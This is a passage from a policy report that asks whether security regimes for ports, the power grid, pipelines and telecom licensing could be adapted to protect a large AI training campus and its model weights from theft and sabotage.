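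Coast Guard specialists will test a network, but only if its owner asks. They carried out 60 assessments across the whole industry from January 2021 to September 2024. Some owners were reluctant to let their regulator into their systems, even though the tests were free. AI companies would probably feel the same way about the Commerce Department. In 2024, Coast Guard Cyber Command found default passwords or similar credentials on two-thirds of the systems its teams inspected. Owners who ask for an inspection may not be typical, so the rate for the whole industry could be higher or lower.

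Poor records make the regime hard to evaluate. The auditors found 31 vessel inspection records that seemed to concern cybersecurity, and none carried the label that inspectors were supposed to use. The Coast Guard's list of maritime cyber incidents included one that seemed to involve a water utility. GAO's tracking page, which describes Coast Guard actions up to September 2025, lists all five of the audit's recommendations as open, with one partly addressed.

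More than 2 million people were in the worker credential program in August 2025, according to GAO. When the government tested electronic card readers at ports, the results were incomplete and inaccurate, so in 2013 GAO urged Congress to halt the rule on card readers until someone had shown that the credential improved security. The Coast Guard issued the rule anyway in 2016. It later commissioned a RAND study of the rule's costs and benefits, and was considering changes when HSToday covered the study.

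Ports have also had serious cyberattacks under this regime. In 2019, ransomware shut down a port facility's main operations for 30 hours and weakened its physical security by disrupting cameras and door controls. None of this evidence shows how many attacks the plans have prevented, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

### A port-style law for the example campus

The port security rules in 33 CFR Part 105 wouldn't apply to an AI compute campus unless ships docked there, so Congress would have to pass a new statute defining which sites it covers.

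A power threshold is the easiest to check from outside, but it becomes outdated. A threshold of 1 gigawatt of computing equipment would cover the example campus but miss Abilene, which is faster despite using less power. A threshold in operations per second could cover both, but companies would have to declare their chips, and the law would have to count linked buildings together so that companies couldn't avoid it by splitting a site.

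A threshold based on model capability comes closest to measuring what a thief wants. The NSA already decides which models are "covered frontier models" under the June 2026 order. But nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until it has been trained, and by then the site should already be secure. Port law adds requirements for terminals that handle certain dangerous cargoes. An AI security law could similarly cover sites based on their computing capacity and put those holding the weights of a covered model in a stricter tier.

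Choosing who should approve the plans is harder. CISA approved security plans for chemical plants until 2023, but it has far fewer staff now. The NSA probably knows the most about the attackers, but it isn't a regulator, and companies might hesitate to give an intelligence agency a map of their networks. There are so few frontier sites that a small CISA team with NSA advisers could probably handle the approvals.

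| Port rule | Version for the example campus |
| --- | --- |
| Vulnerability assessment | The cloud company and the AI company do it together and list every route by which weights could leave |
| Approved plan | The cloud company files it; the AI company is responsible for the part on weights |
| Security officer | One at each company, because neither can see the whole site |
| Worker credential | Background checks for anyone who can reach the racks, in person or remotely |
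| Drills | A cooling failure, an intruder on the maintenance network, a suspected copying of weights |
| Alert levels | At the highest level, cut nearly all outside connections |
| Inspections | Inspectors test the network as well as reading the plan |
| Power to stop operations | An order to disconnect the site or suspend training |

A port-style security plan would protect an AI data center against sabotage about as well as it protects a port. A rule separating the office network from the pump controllers would directly help against an attack on the cooling system. The plan would also have to cover the developer's equipment.

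The analogy with ports fails for theft. Port plans exist to prevent a "transportation security incident", which means one that causes significant loss of life, environmental damage, disruption of transport or economic disruption in a particular area. Copying a model's weights causes none of these at the campus, so a statute that borrowed the definition could let the AI company leave its most valuable asset out of its plan.

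The port rules also rely on stolen goods having to pass a gate. A terabyte of model weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection, far less than the 12 hours a terminal gets to respond to a higher alert level, and closing the campus afterwards would not bring the weights back. Limiting outgoing data would help more. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months, and a site that only trains models has little reason to send out much data. But the AI company eventually has to move the finished weights elsewhere to serve customers, which requires an exception to the limit, and a thief would look for that exception.

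A copy of the weights in a small data center is worth as much to a thief as the one on the campus, but no threshold in megawatts or operations per second would cover that data center. The AI company's duty to protect the weights would have to apply wherever a copy is held, so the government would be approving a plan for a company as well as for a site. The cloud company at each site would still need its own duties, because it controls the machines.

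## What do electricity and pipeline rules require, and how far do they reach data centers?

The example campus may soon have to follow federal grid rules because it draws 1.3 gigawatts, enough to disturb the grid around it. A body led by the power industry drafts those rules, and a federal agency approves them. Pipeline companies followed voluntary advice until a ransomware attack in 2021 and have worked under emergency directives since. Both systems protect the supply of energy, so neither covers the model weights on a customer's machines.

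### How a blackout produced binding standards

On August 14, 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut off. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its staff did not see the problem growing. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Investigators found that companies had broken several of the industry's reliability rules, but the rules were voluntary and nobody could fine the companies.

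Congress changed that in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, to certify one organization to write reliability standards. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006. NERC drafts a standard with industry experts, companies vote on it, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC approves it or sends it back. Either NERC or FERC can enforce an approved standard, as FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains. FERC can order NERC to address a specific problem by a deadline, but it doesn't write the standard.

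Six regional organizations do most of the auditing. At least every three years, they audit the companies that run the grid in real time. The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined a company it did not name $10 million for 127 violations of its security standards.

The people who write these standards know the equipment, but the process can be slow. In January 2023, FERC ordered a standard on detecting intruders already inside a company's network. It approved the standard in June 2025, and some sites have until 2030 to comply. In those seven years, an AI company would probably replace most of the machines that such a standard was meant to protect.

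### What the grid's security standards require

NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, which FERC first approved in 2008, start by requiring a power company to list the control systems whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes and to assign each one to a high, medium or low impact tier. The largest control centers are in the high tier. A power plant with at least 1,500 megawatts at one location can be in the medium tier, and so can a control room that runs several smaller plants adding up to 1,500. According to POWER Magazine's *Understanding NERC Impact Ratings and Compliance Timing for Generation Control Facilities* (2026), this threshold surprises some operators.

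Systems in the upper two tiers carry the heaviest duties:

- **Staff:** the company checks identity and seven years of criminal history before giving someone access, and removes access within 24 hours when the person leaves.
- **Remote access:** outside connections to control systems pass through an intermediate machine with encryption and multifactor authentication, and the company must be able to cut off a vendor's session.
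- **Supply chain:** purchasing plans must cover how vendors report security incidents and flaws, and how the company checks that software is genuine.
- **Incidents:** the company reports a compromise within an hour of identifying it, and an attempted compromise by the end of the next day.

The incident rule is much stricter than CISA's proposed rule, which sets a 72-hour deadline and does not cover failed attempts. The remote access rule would also help at the example campus, where a maintenance connection may be the easiest route to the weights.

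Low-impact systems have lighter requirements, mainly basic access controls and a response plan, but a capable attacker may still target them. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent most of 2023 inside a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, which learned of the intrusion from the FBI.

The standards have no tier for electricity customers, so they put no duties on anyone at the campus. If NERC extended its power plant threshold to customers unchanged, the campus would fall in the lowest tier, because its 1,300 megawatts is below the threshold of 1,500. One standard protects confidential information, but only information that would help someone attack the grid, such as network diagrams of control systems.

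### Metcalf and physical security

In April 2013 attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, then fired more than 100 rifle rounds at it in about 19 minutes, disabling 17 transformers. Grid operators rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but the damage cost more than $15 million.

In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, which FERC approved that November. The standard requires each transmission owner to identify which of its large substations could cause cascading failures if destroyed, and an independent reviewer checks the list. The owner then assesses the threats to each site and writes a security plan, which an outside expert also reviews. No government agency has to approve the plan, whereas the Coast Guard approves security plans for ports. FERC had proposed letting government agencies add sites to an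 owner's list, but dropped the idea.

The cascading test leaves out most substations. In December 2022, gunfire damaged two smaller ones in Moore County, North Carolina, cutting power to about 45,000 customers, some for days. NERC (2026) listed revised standards on physical security and network monitoring for adoption on the agenda for a mid-2026 board meeting.

The same test works badly for a training site, because it measures only harm to the grid, not to the customer. The substation that feeds the example campus would be on the list only if losing it could bring down the wider system. An attacker who wanted to delay the tenant's next model could destroy an unlisted substation, and replacing its transformers could take months.

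### Pipelines and the Colonial attack

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, shut down for about five days after ransomware hit its business computers. The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Gas stations in the Southeast ran dry, and the company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been responsible for pipeline security for years. Congress authorized it to regulate in 2007, but the agency relied on voluntary guidelines, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*. GAO found that the office in charge had shrunk to one employee in 2014.

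TSA issued its first security directive within three weeks of the attack, under an emergency power that let it skip the usual public comment period. The directive binds a company only if TSA has notified it that its pipeline or liquefied natural gas facility is critical (*Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01D*, 2024). Companies had to report a cyber incident to CISA within 12 hours, which TSA later extended to 24, and name a coordinator who could be reached at all hours.

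A second directive, in July 2021, listed specific technical measures with deadlines. Pipeline companies complained that TSA had written rules for office computers and applied them to pumps and valves, where installing a patch quickly can mean stopping the equipment. A year later, TSA (2022) replaced many of the instructions with "performance-based" measures, which set the required result and let each company choose the method.

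A covered company must now submit a cybersecurity plan to TSA for approval. The plan must identify critical systems and provide for separate networks, access controls and continuous monitoring for intruders, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the security company Dragos of the version that took effect in May 2025. The company must also test its defenses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Updates Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2023) notes that the 2023 version kept the flexible approach but added detail on testing, reporting and documentation.

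TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railroads in November 2024. More than a year later, the duties still came from the directives, which TSA has renewed about once a year. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* summarizes a January 2026 notice in which TSA asked for comments on the paperwork the directives require.

An agency writing emergency rules for training sites could easily repeat TSA's mistake, because the pumps and chillers in a cooling plant are much like pipeline equipment. TSA issued a directive in about three weeks but took 14 months to produce technical rules that companies found workable. But no agency has similar power over data centers. TSA's own authority covers only transportation, so it might bind the company that pipes gas to a site like Abilene, but not the site.

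### Data centers as users of the grid

NERC's authority is wider than its history suggests, because section 215 covers every "user, owner or operator" of the high-voltage grid (quoted in NERC, 2026). A data center that connects directly to that grid is a user, regardless of what kind of computing it does.

Before July 2026, NERC had studied much smaller disturbances involving data centers in Virginia and cryptocurrency miners in Texas. On July 22, 2026, a fault on the network of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, cleared as expected, but about 3.8 gigawatts of data center demand (roughly three example campuses) disappeared, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). It was the largest event of its kind in the history of PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026).

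Data centers often switch to batteries and generators when the voltage dips, to protect their servers. If many switch at once, power plants suddenly produce far more than customers are using, voltage and frequency rise, and some plants may shut down automatically. Engineers therefore want large sites to have "ride-through", the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

Earlier in the year, NERC (2026) sent grid companies an alert on such loads, but it carried no penalties and was not addressed to the data centers. Six days before the July event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards and registration rules for data centers by December 31. Industry voters passed the standards in October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational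 Load Reliability Requirements*), and FERC still has to approve it.

The proposal covers "computational loads" of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The example campus is 26 times over the power threshold. AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining all count, so a site can't leave the definition by changing what it runs. According to Meier, the August drafts would have these main effects:

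- **Studies:** grid planners would examine each new site before it connects, and the site's owner would have to cooperate.
- **Data:** the owner would report how its equipment reacts to disturbances, how much of the load is computing equipment, and the equipment's expected uses, with updates at least every 13 months.
- **Instructions:** the site would have to follow grid operators' orders, and its operator would train staff to receive them by voice.
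- **Recording:** instruments at the main transformer would capture what happens during a fault.

These duties would fall on whoever "owns and maintains" or "operates" the site. The definition of a site starts with buildings. At the example campus, the developer would probably be the owner. The operator could be the cloud company, or the developer if it runs the power and cooling equipment. The AI company would probably be neither, although it decides when training starts and stops.

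The duty to provide data could give outsiders their first formal notice that the campus trains models. Training matters to grid planners because hundreds of thousands of chips work in step, and the site's demand can jump or drop when they all start or pause. But the information would go only to those planners, who have no role in guarding AI models, and it would not include the tenant's name or the chips' computing speed.

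NERC deferred the harder requirements. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* reports that a working group had urged NERC to go beyond registration and limit how quickly a site's demand can change. The top priority for the next round is ride-through, a site's ability to stay connected during a grid disturbance. Texas RE's *Large Load Risk* reports that Texas already has a ride-through rule, which also limits how quickly sites can resume drawing power after a disturbance, and that a NERC white paper recommends this rule as the national baseline.

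Cybersecurity for data centers is also listed for later, with ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, putting critical infrastructure protection under "Phase 2 & Beyond" in a May presentation. There is a good case for including it, because an attacker who could switch a gigawatt of demand on and off could destabilize a regional grid. If NERC applied its 15-minute test to the campus, the pump controllers would qualify. The software that schedules training jobs might too, because stopping a job can remove hundreds of megawatts of demand within seconds.

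A rule like that might incidentally protect the weights by making the cloud company's network harder to enter. FERC could not lawfully go much further, because Section 215 defines a reliability standard as a requirement for the reliable operation of the high-voltage grid, and stealing a copy of a model's weights doesn't affect the grid's operation.

### Connection and curtailment

FERC and the states share the decisions about whether a data center campus gets power and who must cut back in a shortage, but they disagree about which decisions belong to whom. NERC's standards don't settle who gets power or who must cut back.

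In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads. By April, FERC had ordered PJM to write clear rules for customers that sit beside a power plant and can limit what they draw from the grid, and had approved a special process for large loads in the central United States (FERC, 2026). In June it ordered regional grid operators to justify their connection rules or change them. The orders set out what FERC expects but do not impose one national set of terms, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026).

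PJM had a plan to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new power plants. The example campus has no generation of its own, so the plan would have made it among the first to lose power in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). On November 16 the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM's proposal would study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026).

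Texas has gone furthest among the states. Its Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 megawatts or more. Developers must describe any large backup generators and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere, since companies often apply in several places and build in one. In a grid emergency, ERCOT can require these customers to run those generators or cut their use. Utilities must be able to curtail sites that connected after 2025 when they start rotating outages.

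The law exempts certain customers whose loss of power would endanger life. This is a state category, and a federal critical infrastructure label would not put a training site in it. The example campus would have a weak claim to an exemption anyway, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after an interruption.

A draft rule that Texas regulators published in March 2026 would also charge customers a non-refundable connection fee of $50,000 per megawatt and return the rest of their deposit only after five years at their contracted demand, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. For the example campus, the fee would be $65 million, or about 0.16% of its cost, which is enough to discourage speculative applications but not serious ones.

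### Emergency orders and critical defense facilities

Two parts of the Federal Power Act let the Energy Department give orders in an emergency. (The department also has energy powers under the Defense Production Act.)

Under the older one, section 202(c), the energy secretary can order temporary generation, connections and delivery of electricity during shortages or sudden increases in demand. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used it repeatedly to keep aging power plants open. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department authorized ERCOT to call on backup generators at data centers. A similar order could apply to the example campus if it had generators.

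Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015 with attacks in mind, lets the energy secretary order any owner, user or operator of critical grid equipment to take emergency measures, without notice or a hearing. The president must first declare in writing a "grid security emergency", which can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that seriously threatens the grid. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it if the president finds that the emergency continues. No president declared such an emergency in the section's first ten years.

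Under Section 215A, the energy secretary also designates "critical defense facilities", which must be critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing power from an outside supplier. The statute doesn't limit them to military bases. A designation changes the status of the power lines and plants that serve the facility but belong to someone else, so the secretary can protect them with emergency orders even if the wider grid is safe. It puts no security duties on the facility itself.

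In a May 2025 order on advanced nuclear reactors for national security, President Trump told the energy secretary to start designating AI data centers as critical defense facilities where appropriate, if they are on Energy Department sites or work in coordination with them. That instruction doesn't cover the example campus, which is on private land and does no classified work. The statute might cover it if the tenant's models became important enough to the military.

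With such a designation, if attackers were disrupting the regional grid, the secretary could order the utility to keep supplying the campus while other customers went without power. But because the campus also uses the grid, the secretary might order it to shut down in a different emergency so that hospitals could keep their power.

### The campus under energy rules

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who at the example campus | Duty |
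| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NERC's security standards | In force | Nobody | None; they bind power companies |
| NERC's data center standards | Awaiting FERC approval | Developer, perhaps the cloud company | Register, supply data, follow instructions, record faults |
| Texas law, if the campus were there | In force, with some rules still to come when Texas proposed its connection terms in March | Whoever contracts for the power | Disclose, pay, accept curtailment |
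| Pipeline directives | Temporary, with regular renewals | Nobody | None |
| Section 202(c) | Available in a shortage | Owner of any backup generators | Run them if ordered |
| Section 215A | Needs a presidential declaration | Mainly the utility; the campus as a grid user | Obey emergency orders |

The energy rules would matter most if attackers stopped the cooling. The chips would shut down, cutting demand by up to 1.3 gigawatts, and the grid operator would notice within moments. NERC's working group is also drafting a request for a standard that would require data centers to report unexpected shutdowns and find their causes. Under such a standard, the developer, which runs the cooling plant, could have to explain the shutdown, though it may have no duty to report to CISA.

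If an intruder copied the model weights instead, the chips would keep drawing the same power. The instruments at the transformer would show nothing unusual, and nobody at the campus would have to report the theft to NERC, FERC or the Energy Department.

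## How do telecom licenses carry security conditions?

A company needs federal permission to carry phone calls between the United States and other countries, and the government can attach security conditions to that permission. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communications, has denied this permission to some Chinese carriers and revoked it for others. Chinese hackers still broke into at least eight US communications companies. Building or running the example campus requires no comparable permission.

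### The section 214 authorization

Under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934, a carrier may not build, acquire or operate an interstate line until the FCC certifies that "public convenience and necessity" require it. Congress mainly wanted to stop telephone companies from building duplicate lines and charging customers for them. But the FCC can attach conditions to a certificate, and it treats national security as part of the public interest.

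Most American carriers never apply for a telecom license. In 1999 the FCC gave all domestic carriers blanket authority but kept the power to withdraw it from any of them, as its *Protecting Against National Security Threats in Domestic Telecommunications Service* (2026) explains. International service still requires an individual application. The applicant must name every owner with a stake of 10% or more and, after approval, report changes to its details within 30 days.

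### Team Telecom

The FCC sends applications that raise foreign ownership questions to a committee known as Team Telecom. Its members are the departments of Justice (the chair), Defense and Homeland Security, according to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom*. The committee can advise the FCC to grant a license, grant it with conditions or deny it. It can also reopen licenses that the FCC granted years ago. A 2020 executive order formalized this long-standing process, allowing 120 days for a first review and 90 more for difficult cases.

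The conditions are usually set out in an agreement between the company and the Justice Department, and the FCC makes compliance a term of the license. A simple agreement might limit who can access customer records and let officials visit the company's sites. A stricter one might require a government-approved security officer, background checks on staff and approval of equipment suppliers. Operators under these agreements also face regular audits and stricter rules on reporting breaches, according to a 2024 article on JD Supra. The law firm Wiley's *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements* explains that the government expects companies to verify their own compliance independently, which in specialized industries may mean using a third-party monitor.

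Marlink, a satellite communications company, agreed in 2022 to control foreign employees' access to US infrastructure and customer information, and to notify the Justice Department before granting any. The FCC found that Marlink's screening had failed and that foreign employees had gained access without the required notice. In January 2026 the company agreed to pay $175,000 and adopt a compliance plan (FCC). Mayer Brown's *FCC Enforces Team Telecom Mitigation Commitments Against Marlink* (2026) describes the settlement as part of a wider move toward penalizing breaches of security agreements. That payment would be small for a large cloud company, but CFIUS, which negotiates similar agreements over foreign investments, disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile in 2024 for failing to prevent and report unauthorized access to data.

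Marlink's condition and Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic both concern foreign employees. But Marlink knew the condition in advance and could meet it one employee at a time, while Anthropic had to shut out every foreign national almost at once.

### Refusing a license and taking one back

China Mobile's US subsidiary applied for an international license in 2011, and the FCC refused it in May 2019. The FCC had no public evidence that the subsidiary had spied on anyone. It based the refusal on the Chinese government's control of the company and the government's likely intention and ability to use the license to harm US security. It also concluded that no agreement could address the risk, because an agreement works only if the company is willing to keep it.

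According to Bloomberg Law, China Telecom operated under 2007 authorizations that were conditional on its compliance with a letter of assurance. In April 2020 Team Telecom used its new power to review existing licenses, described in Crowell & Moring's *Team Telecom Recommends that the FCC Revoke China Telecom's Authorizations*, to recommend revoking them. The FCC did so in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services that depended on the authorizations. Among other things, the FCC found that China Telecom's network had misrouted large amounts of traffic, often for months and sometimes including US government traffic.

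A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. The FCC also revoked the authority of China Unicom and of two related companies, Pacific Networks and ComNet, and courts upheld those revocations too. The government can therefore defend a revocation based on what an owner could do with its access, without proving that the owner has done it.

Losing a license had a limited effect. Section 214 covers common-carrier service, which the FCC currently interprets as excluding internet-based services. The three big Chinese carriers kept equipment in American data centers and went on selling services that need no license. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a report by the House Select Committee on China, found that the FCC could limit what they sold but could not remove their equipment or network connections. The committee also found internet routing anomalies that coincided with Chinese hacking campaigns,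 though this doesn't show that the carriers took part.

In April 2026 the FCC proposed excluding companies on its national security list from the 1999 blanket authority, and asked whether carriers should have to stop connecting to data centers those companies own or run. In November it barred the three carriers from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, has introduced a bill to bar high-risk carriers from owning or operating US data centers and from selling cloud services to US customers, with a fine of $1 million a day. His office calls a section 214 order "a license to sell regulated telecom service, not a physical eviction order" (Scott, 2026, *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill*). Harrigan said frontier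 AI labs and data center owners had raised concerns with him. He expects the bill to wait for the next Congress.

Under the bill, the cloud company at the example campus might count as an American partner of a banned company, and face the same fine, if it rented a rack to one of these carriers. The bill would require nothing of a campus without such ties.

### Outages, wiretaps and banned equipment

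Other duties apply to carriers whether or not they have foreign owners.

Under the FCC's 2025 rules, most phone companies had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 900,000 user-minutes. A 30-minute outage, for example, met the threshold if it potentially affected 30,000 users. Companies had to notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering the outage, file an initial report within 72 hours, and file a final report within 30 days. The FCC normally keeps these reports confidential.

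The rule covers accidents as well as attacks, and the FCC can use the reports to look for recurring faults. In February 2024 a configuration error at AT&T cut off service for about 12 hours and blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911. A four-day cooling failure at the example campus would cut off no phone users, so an equivalent rule for computing would need its own unit, such as accelerator-hours. In that unit, the loss would be 48 million accelerator-hours.

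The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build networks that let them carry out court-ordered wiretaps and hand over call records. In 2005 the FCC extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A carrier must also ensure that nobody can activate an interception on its premises without lawful authority and the involvement of one of its employees. CALEA doesn't apply to a company that rents out computers.

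**Banned equipment.** A 2020 law requires the FCC to publish a "Covered List" of equipment and services that pose "an unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC must add a product when Congress or one of several national security bodies finds that it poses such a risk, and doesn't judge the risk itself. New products on the list generally can't get the FCC authorization needed for sale in the United States, although owners can usually keep using what they have.

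The FCC's list began with companies such as Huawei and ZTE and now also covers whole types of foreign-made products. In March 2026 the FCC added consumer-grade routers, partly because hackers had exploited such devices, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. In July it added foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robots, and voted to bar sales of devices with key components from listed companies (CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026)). Data centers use inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current, in their backup power systems. But the definition of a covered inverter now depends on whether the device interacts with the utility grid, so ordinary backup equipment is less likely to fall under it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

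Removing installed equipment took far longer and cost far more than Congress had planned. In December 2020 Congress gave the FCC $1.9 billion to reimburse smaller carriers, many of them rural, for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the eligible costs came to $4.98 billion. From 2022 the FCC could pay only about 39.5% of each claim, and it granted carriers repeated extensions, so equipment the government had called an unacceptable risk stayed in use. Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024.

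Complying with a similar ban on, say, Chinese-made cooling controllers would cost less, because it would affect a few dozen training sites rather than thousands of cell towers. The sites' owners also have more money than rural phone companies, so Congress might not need to pay for the replacements. The work could still be delayed if every site ordered the same parts at once.

### The president's wartime powers

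Section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the president override the ordinary rules. During a war, the president can order carriers to give priority to communications essential to national defense. The president's power over radio stations is broader. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, the president can close stations or put them under government control.

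The threshold is higher for wire facilities, which Congress added to the law in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. The president must first proclaim a state or threat of war, and can then suspend the FCC's rules for these facilities, close them, remove their equipment or let a federal agency run them. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. The law also lets Congress end it sooner by a resolution that the president doesn't sign, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision against such vetoes makes that provision doubtful. The government must pay owners fair compensation. An owner who rejects the amount receives 75% of it and can sue for the rest.

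Whether this power covers the example campus depends on what counts as a facility for wire communication. The Act's definition includes equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire or cable. That plausibly covers the campus's routers and outside fiber, but including its 500,000 accelerators, which do calculations, would stretch the definition. A president could therefore probably cut the campus's outside connections in a war, but seizing the whole site under this section would face a serious legal challenge.

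### Salt Typhoon

In September 2024, press reports revealed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into American phone networks. The FCC (2025) said the group had breached at least eight communications companies. According to the FBI and CISA, the hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government and politics, and copied information that law enforcement had sought under court orders.

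The law required every carrier to maintain systems for wiretapping its customers' calls, which gave a foreign intelligence service a strong reason to find and attack those systems.

Few of the licensing tools applied to this attack. Team Telecom's agreements are aimed at foreign owners, but AT&T and Verizon, which both confirmed that the group had targeted them, are American companies. Section 214 itself sets no minimum cybersecurity standards. Some of the weaknesses were basic. Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official, said in December 2024 that at one carrier a single administrator account had access to more than 100,000 routers.

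T-Mobile is a partial exception because it has a German majority owner and a CFIUS security agreement. It said it had blocked intruders who came through another provider's network before they reached customers' calls. But this is the company's own account, and the agreement hadn't prevented T-Mobile's earlier violations.

In January 2025, days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that the 1994 wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that communications companies keep a cybersecurity plan and certify it every year. Three trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider. On November 20, 2025, the commission, by then under a Republican majority, voted 2 to 1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal.

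According to TechSpot, Chairman Brendan Carr argued that the ruling had turned a law about lawful wiretaps into a general cybersecurity statute with vague and burdensome duties. The FCC also said that the proposed requirements would have been ineffective and that carriers had strengthened their defenses since the attack through months of work with the agency.

Commissioner Anna Gomez, who voted against the withdrawal, called the attack a wake-up call. Her main complaint in Gomez (2025), *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, is that companies have few incentives to fix the weaknesses that made it possible. The January ruling also had support outside the Democratic Party. Staff from the free-market R Street Institute had joined the privacy group EPIC (2025) to lobby for it, arguing that a law banning unauthorized interception obliges carriers to protect the data.

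The majority's legal argument was probably the better one, and at least respectable. The law's security clause covers who can activate a wiretap on the carrier's premises, and a duty to secure every router goes well beyond that. Supporters of the duty can answer that a carrier can't control who activates a wiretap if strangers have administrator accounts. On policy, Gomez's point seems stronger. Carriers could have secured their networks voluntarily before 2024, and the public can't check whether they have done so since. Even if the FCC had lost in court, it could still have been right that carriers needed a binding minimum, which Congress would then have had to set.

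The FCC withdrew the ruling without replacing it with a general security duty. Its 2026 measures mainly concern foreign owners and foreign equipment, so they would not have closed that administrator account.

### What a license for the example campus could require

A licensing requirement could bar anyone from running a frontier training facility without federal approval and make security a condition of keeping the license. Some terms from telecom licenses would be easy to apply. The developer, cloud company and AI company would each have to disclose any owner with a stake of 10% or more, report changes within 30 days, and accept audits and inspections.

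Personnel checks would have to go further than Marlink's. They should cover everyone who can administer the machines that hold the weights, including American employees and outside vendors, because a technician of any nationality can be bribed. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so requiring them to notify the government about each one with access would be a burden, but much less of one than a ban.

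The Salt Typhoon hacks suggest two changes to the telecom model. The license should set minimum technical security requirements for every site, whoever owns it, such as a limit on outgoing data and a separate maintenance network. It should also avoid a permanent government connection to the training machines. A remote monitoring system that could read the weights would be a target for the same reason that wiretap systems were. On-site inspections would give attackers less of an opening.

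Revoking a license would be an awkward penalty for AI compute. China Telecom's customers could switch carriers within 60 days, but the AI company might have nowhere else to train, and the owners would have $40 billion of idle property. Officials would probably hesitate to revoke the license, and the companies would know it. Substantial fines, an outside monitor or an order to cut off one vendor would be more credible.

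No existing agency is an obvious choice to issue the license:

| Body | What it would bring | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCC | Decades of licensing, with advice from Team Telecom | Authority over computing, and AI expertise |
| Commerce Department | Export licensing staff and the AI testing center | Power to license domestic use of chips, and perhaps AI companies' trust |
| CISA | Knowledge of infrastructure security | Any licensing power, and enough staff |
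| Energy Department | Experience protecting nuclear weapons laboratories | Authority over private campuses |

Congress could give the final decision to one agency and the security review to a committee like Team Telecom. Commerce is probably the most practical licensor, but it also promotes American technology, so the committee would keep it from judging the risks alone. Team Telecom's 2020 deadlines total 210 days, so a review could run while the campus was under construction.

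Local governments would also want a role. Asad Ramzanali told a Senate committee in July that telecom's division of power between federal, state and local authorities could be a model for data centers, with municipal moratoriums and a minimum fee for communities (Ramzanali 2026, *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*). Those powers would address local burdens but do little to secure model weights.

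None of this is possible under current law. The cloud company rents computers to one customer under a private contract, so it isn't a common carrier and section 214 doesn't apply. The existing rules on exports, foreign investment and AI testing don't let any agency license a domestic training site either.

Congress has required licenses from companies that aren't common carriers. Under a 1921 law, anyone who lands a submarine cable in the United States needs a license, including a technology company that uses the cable only for its own traffic. In 2021, Google and Meta accepted security agreements to get government support for a Pacific cable. The agreements required yearly assessments of the risk to sensitive data and limited what a Chinese-owned partner could access. A law licensing AI training sites could follow the same pattern, but it would be harder to draft because a computing threshold,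 unlike a cable landing, is open to dispute and goes out of date.

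## Could compute be regulated as a public utility?

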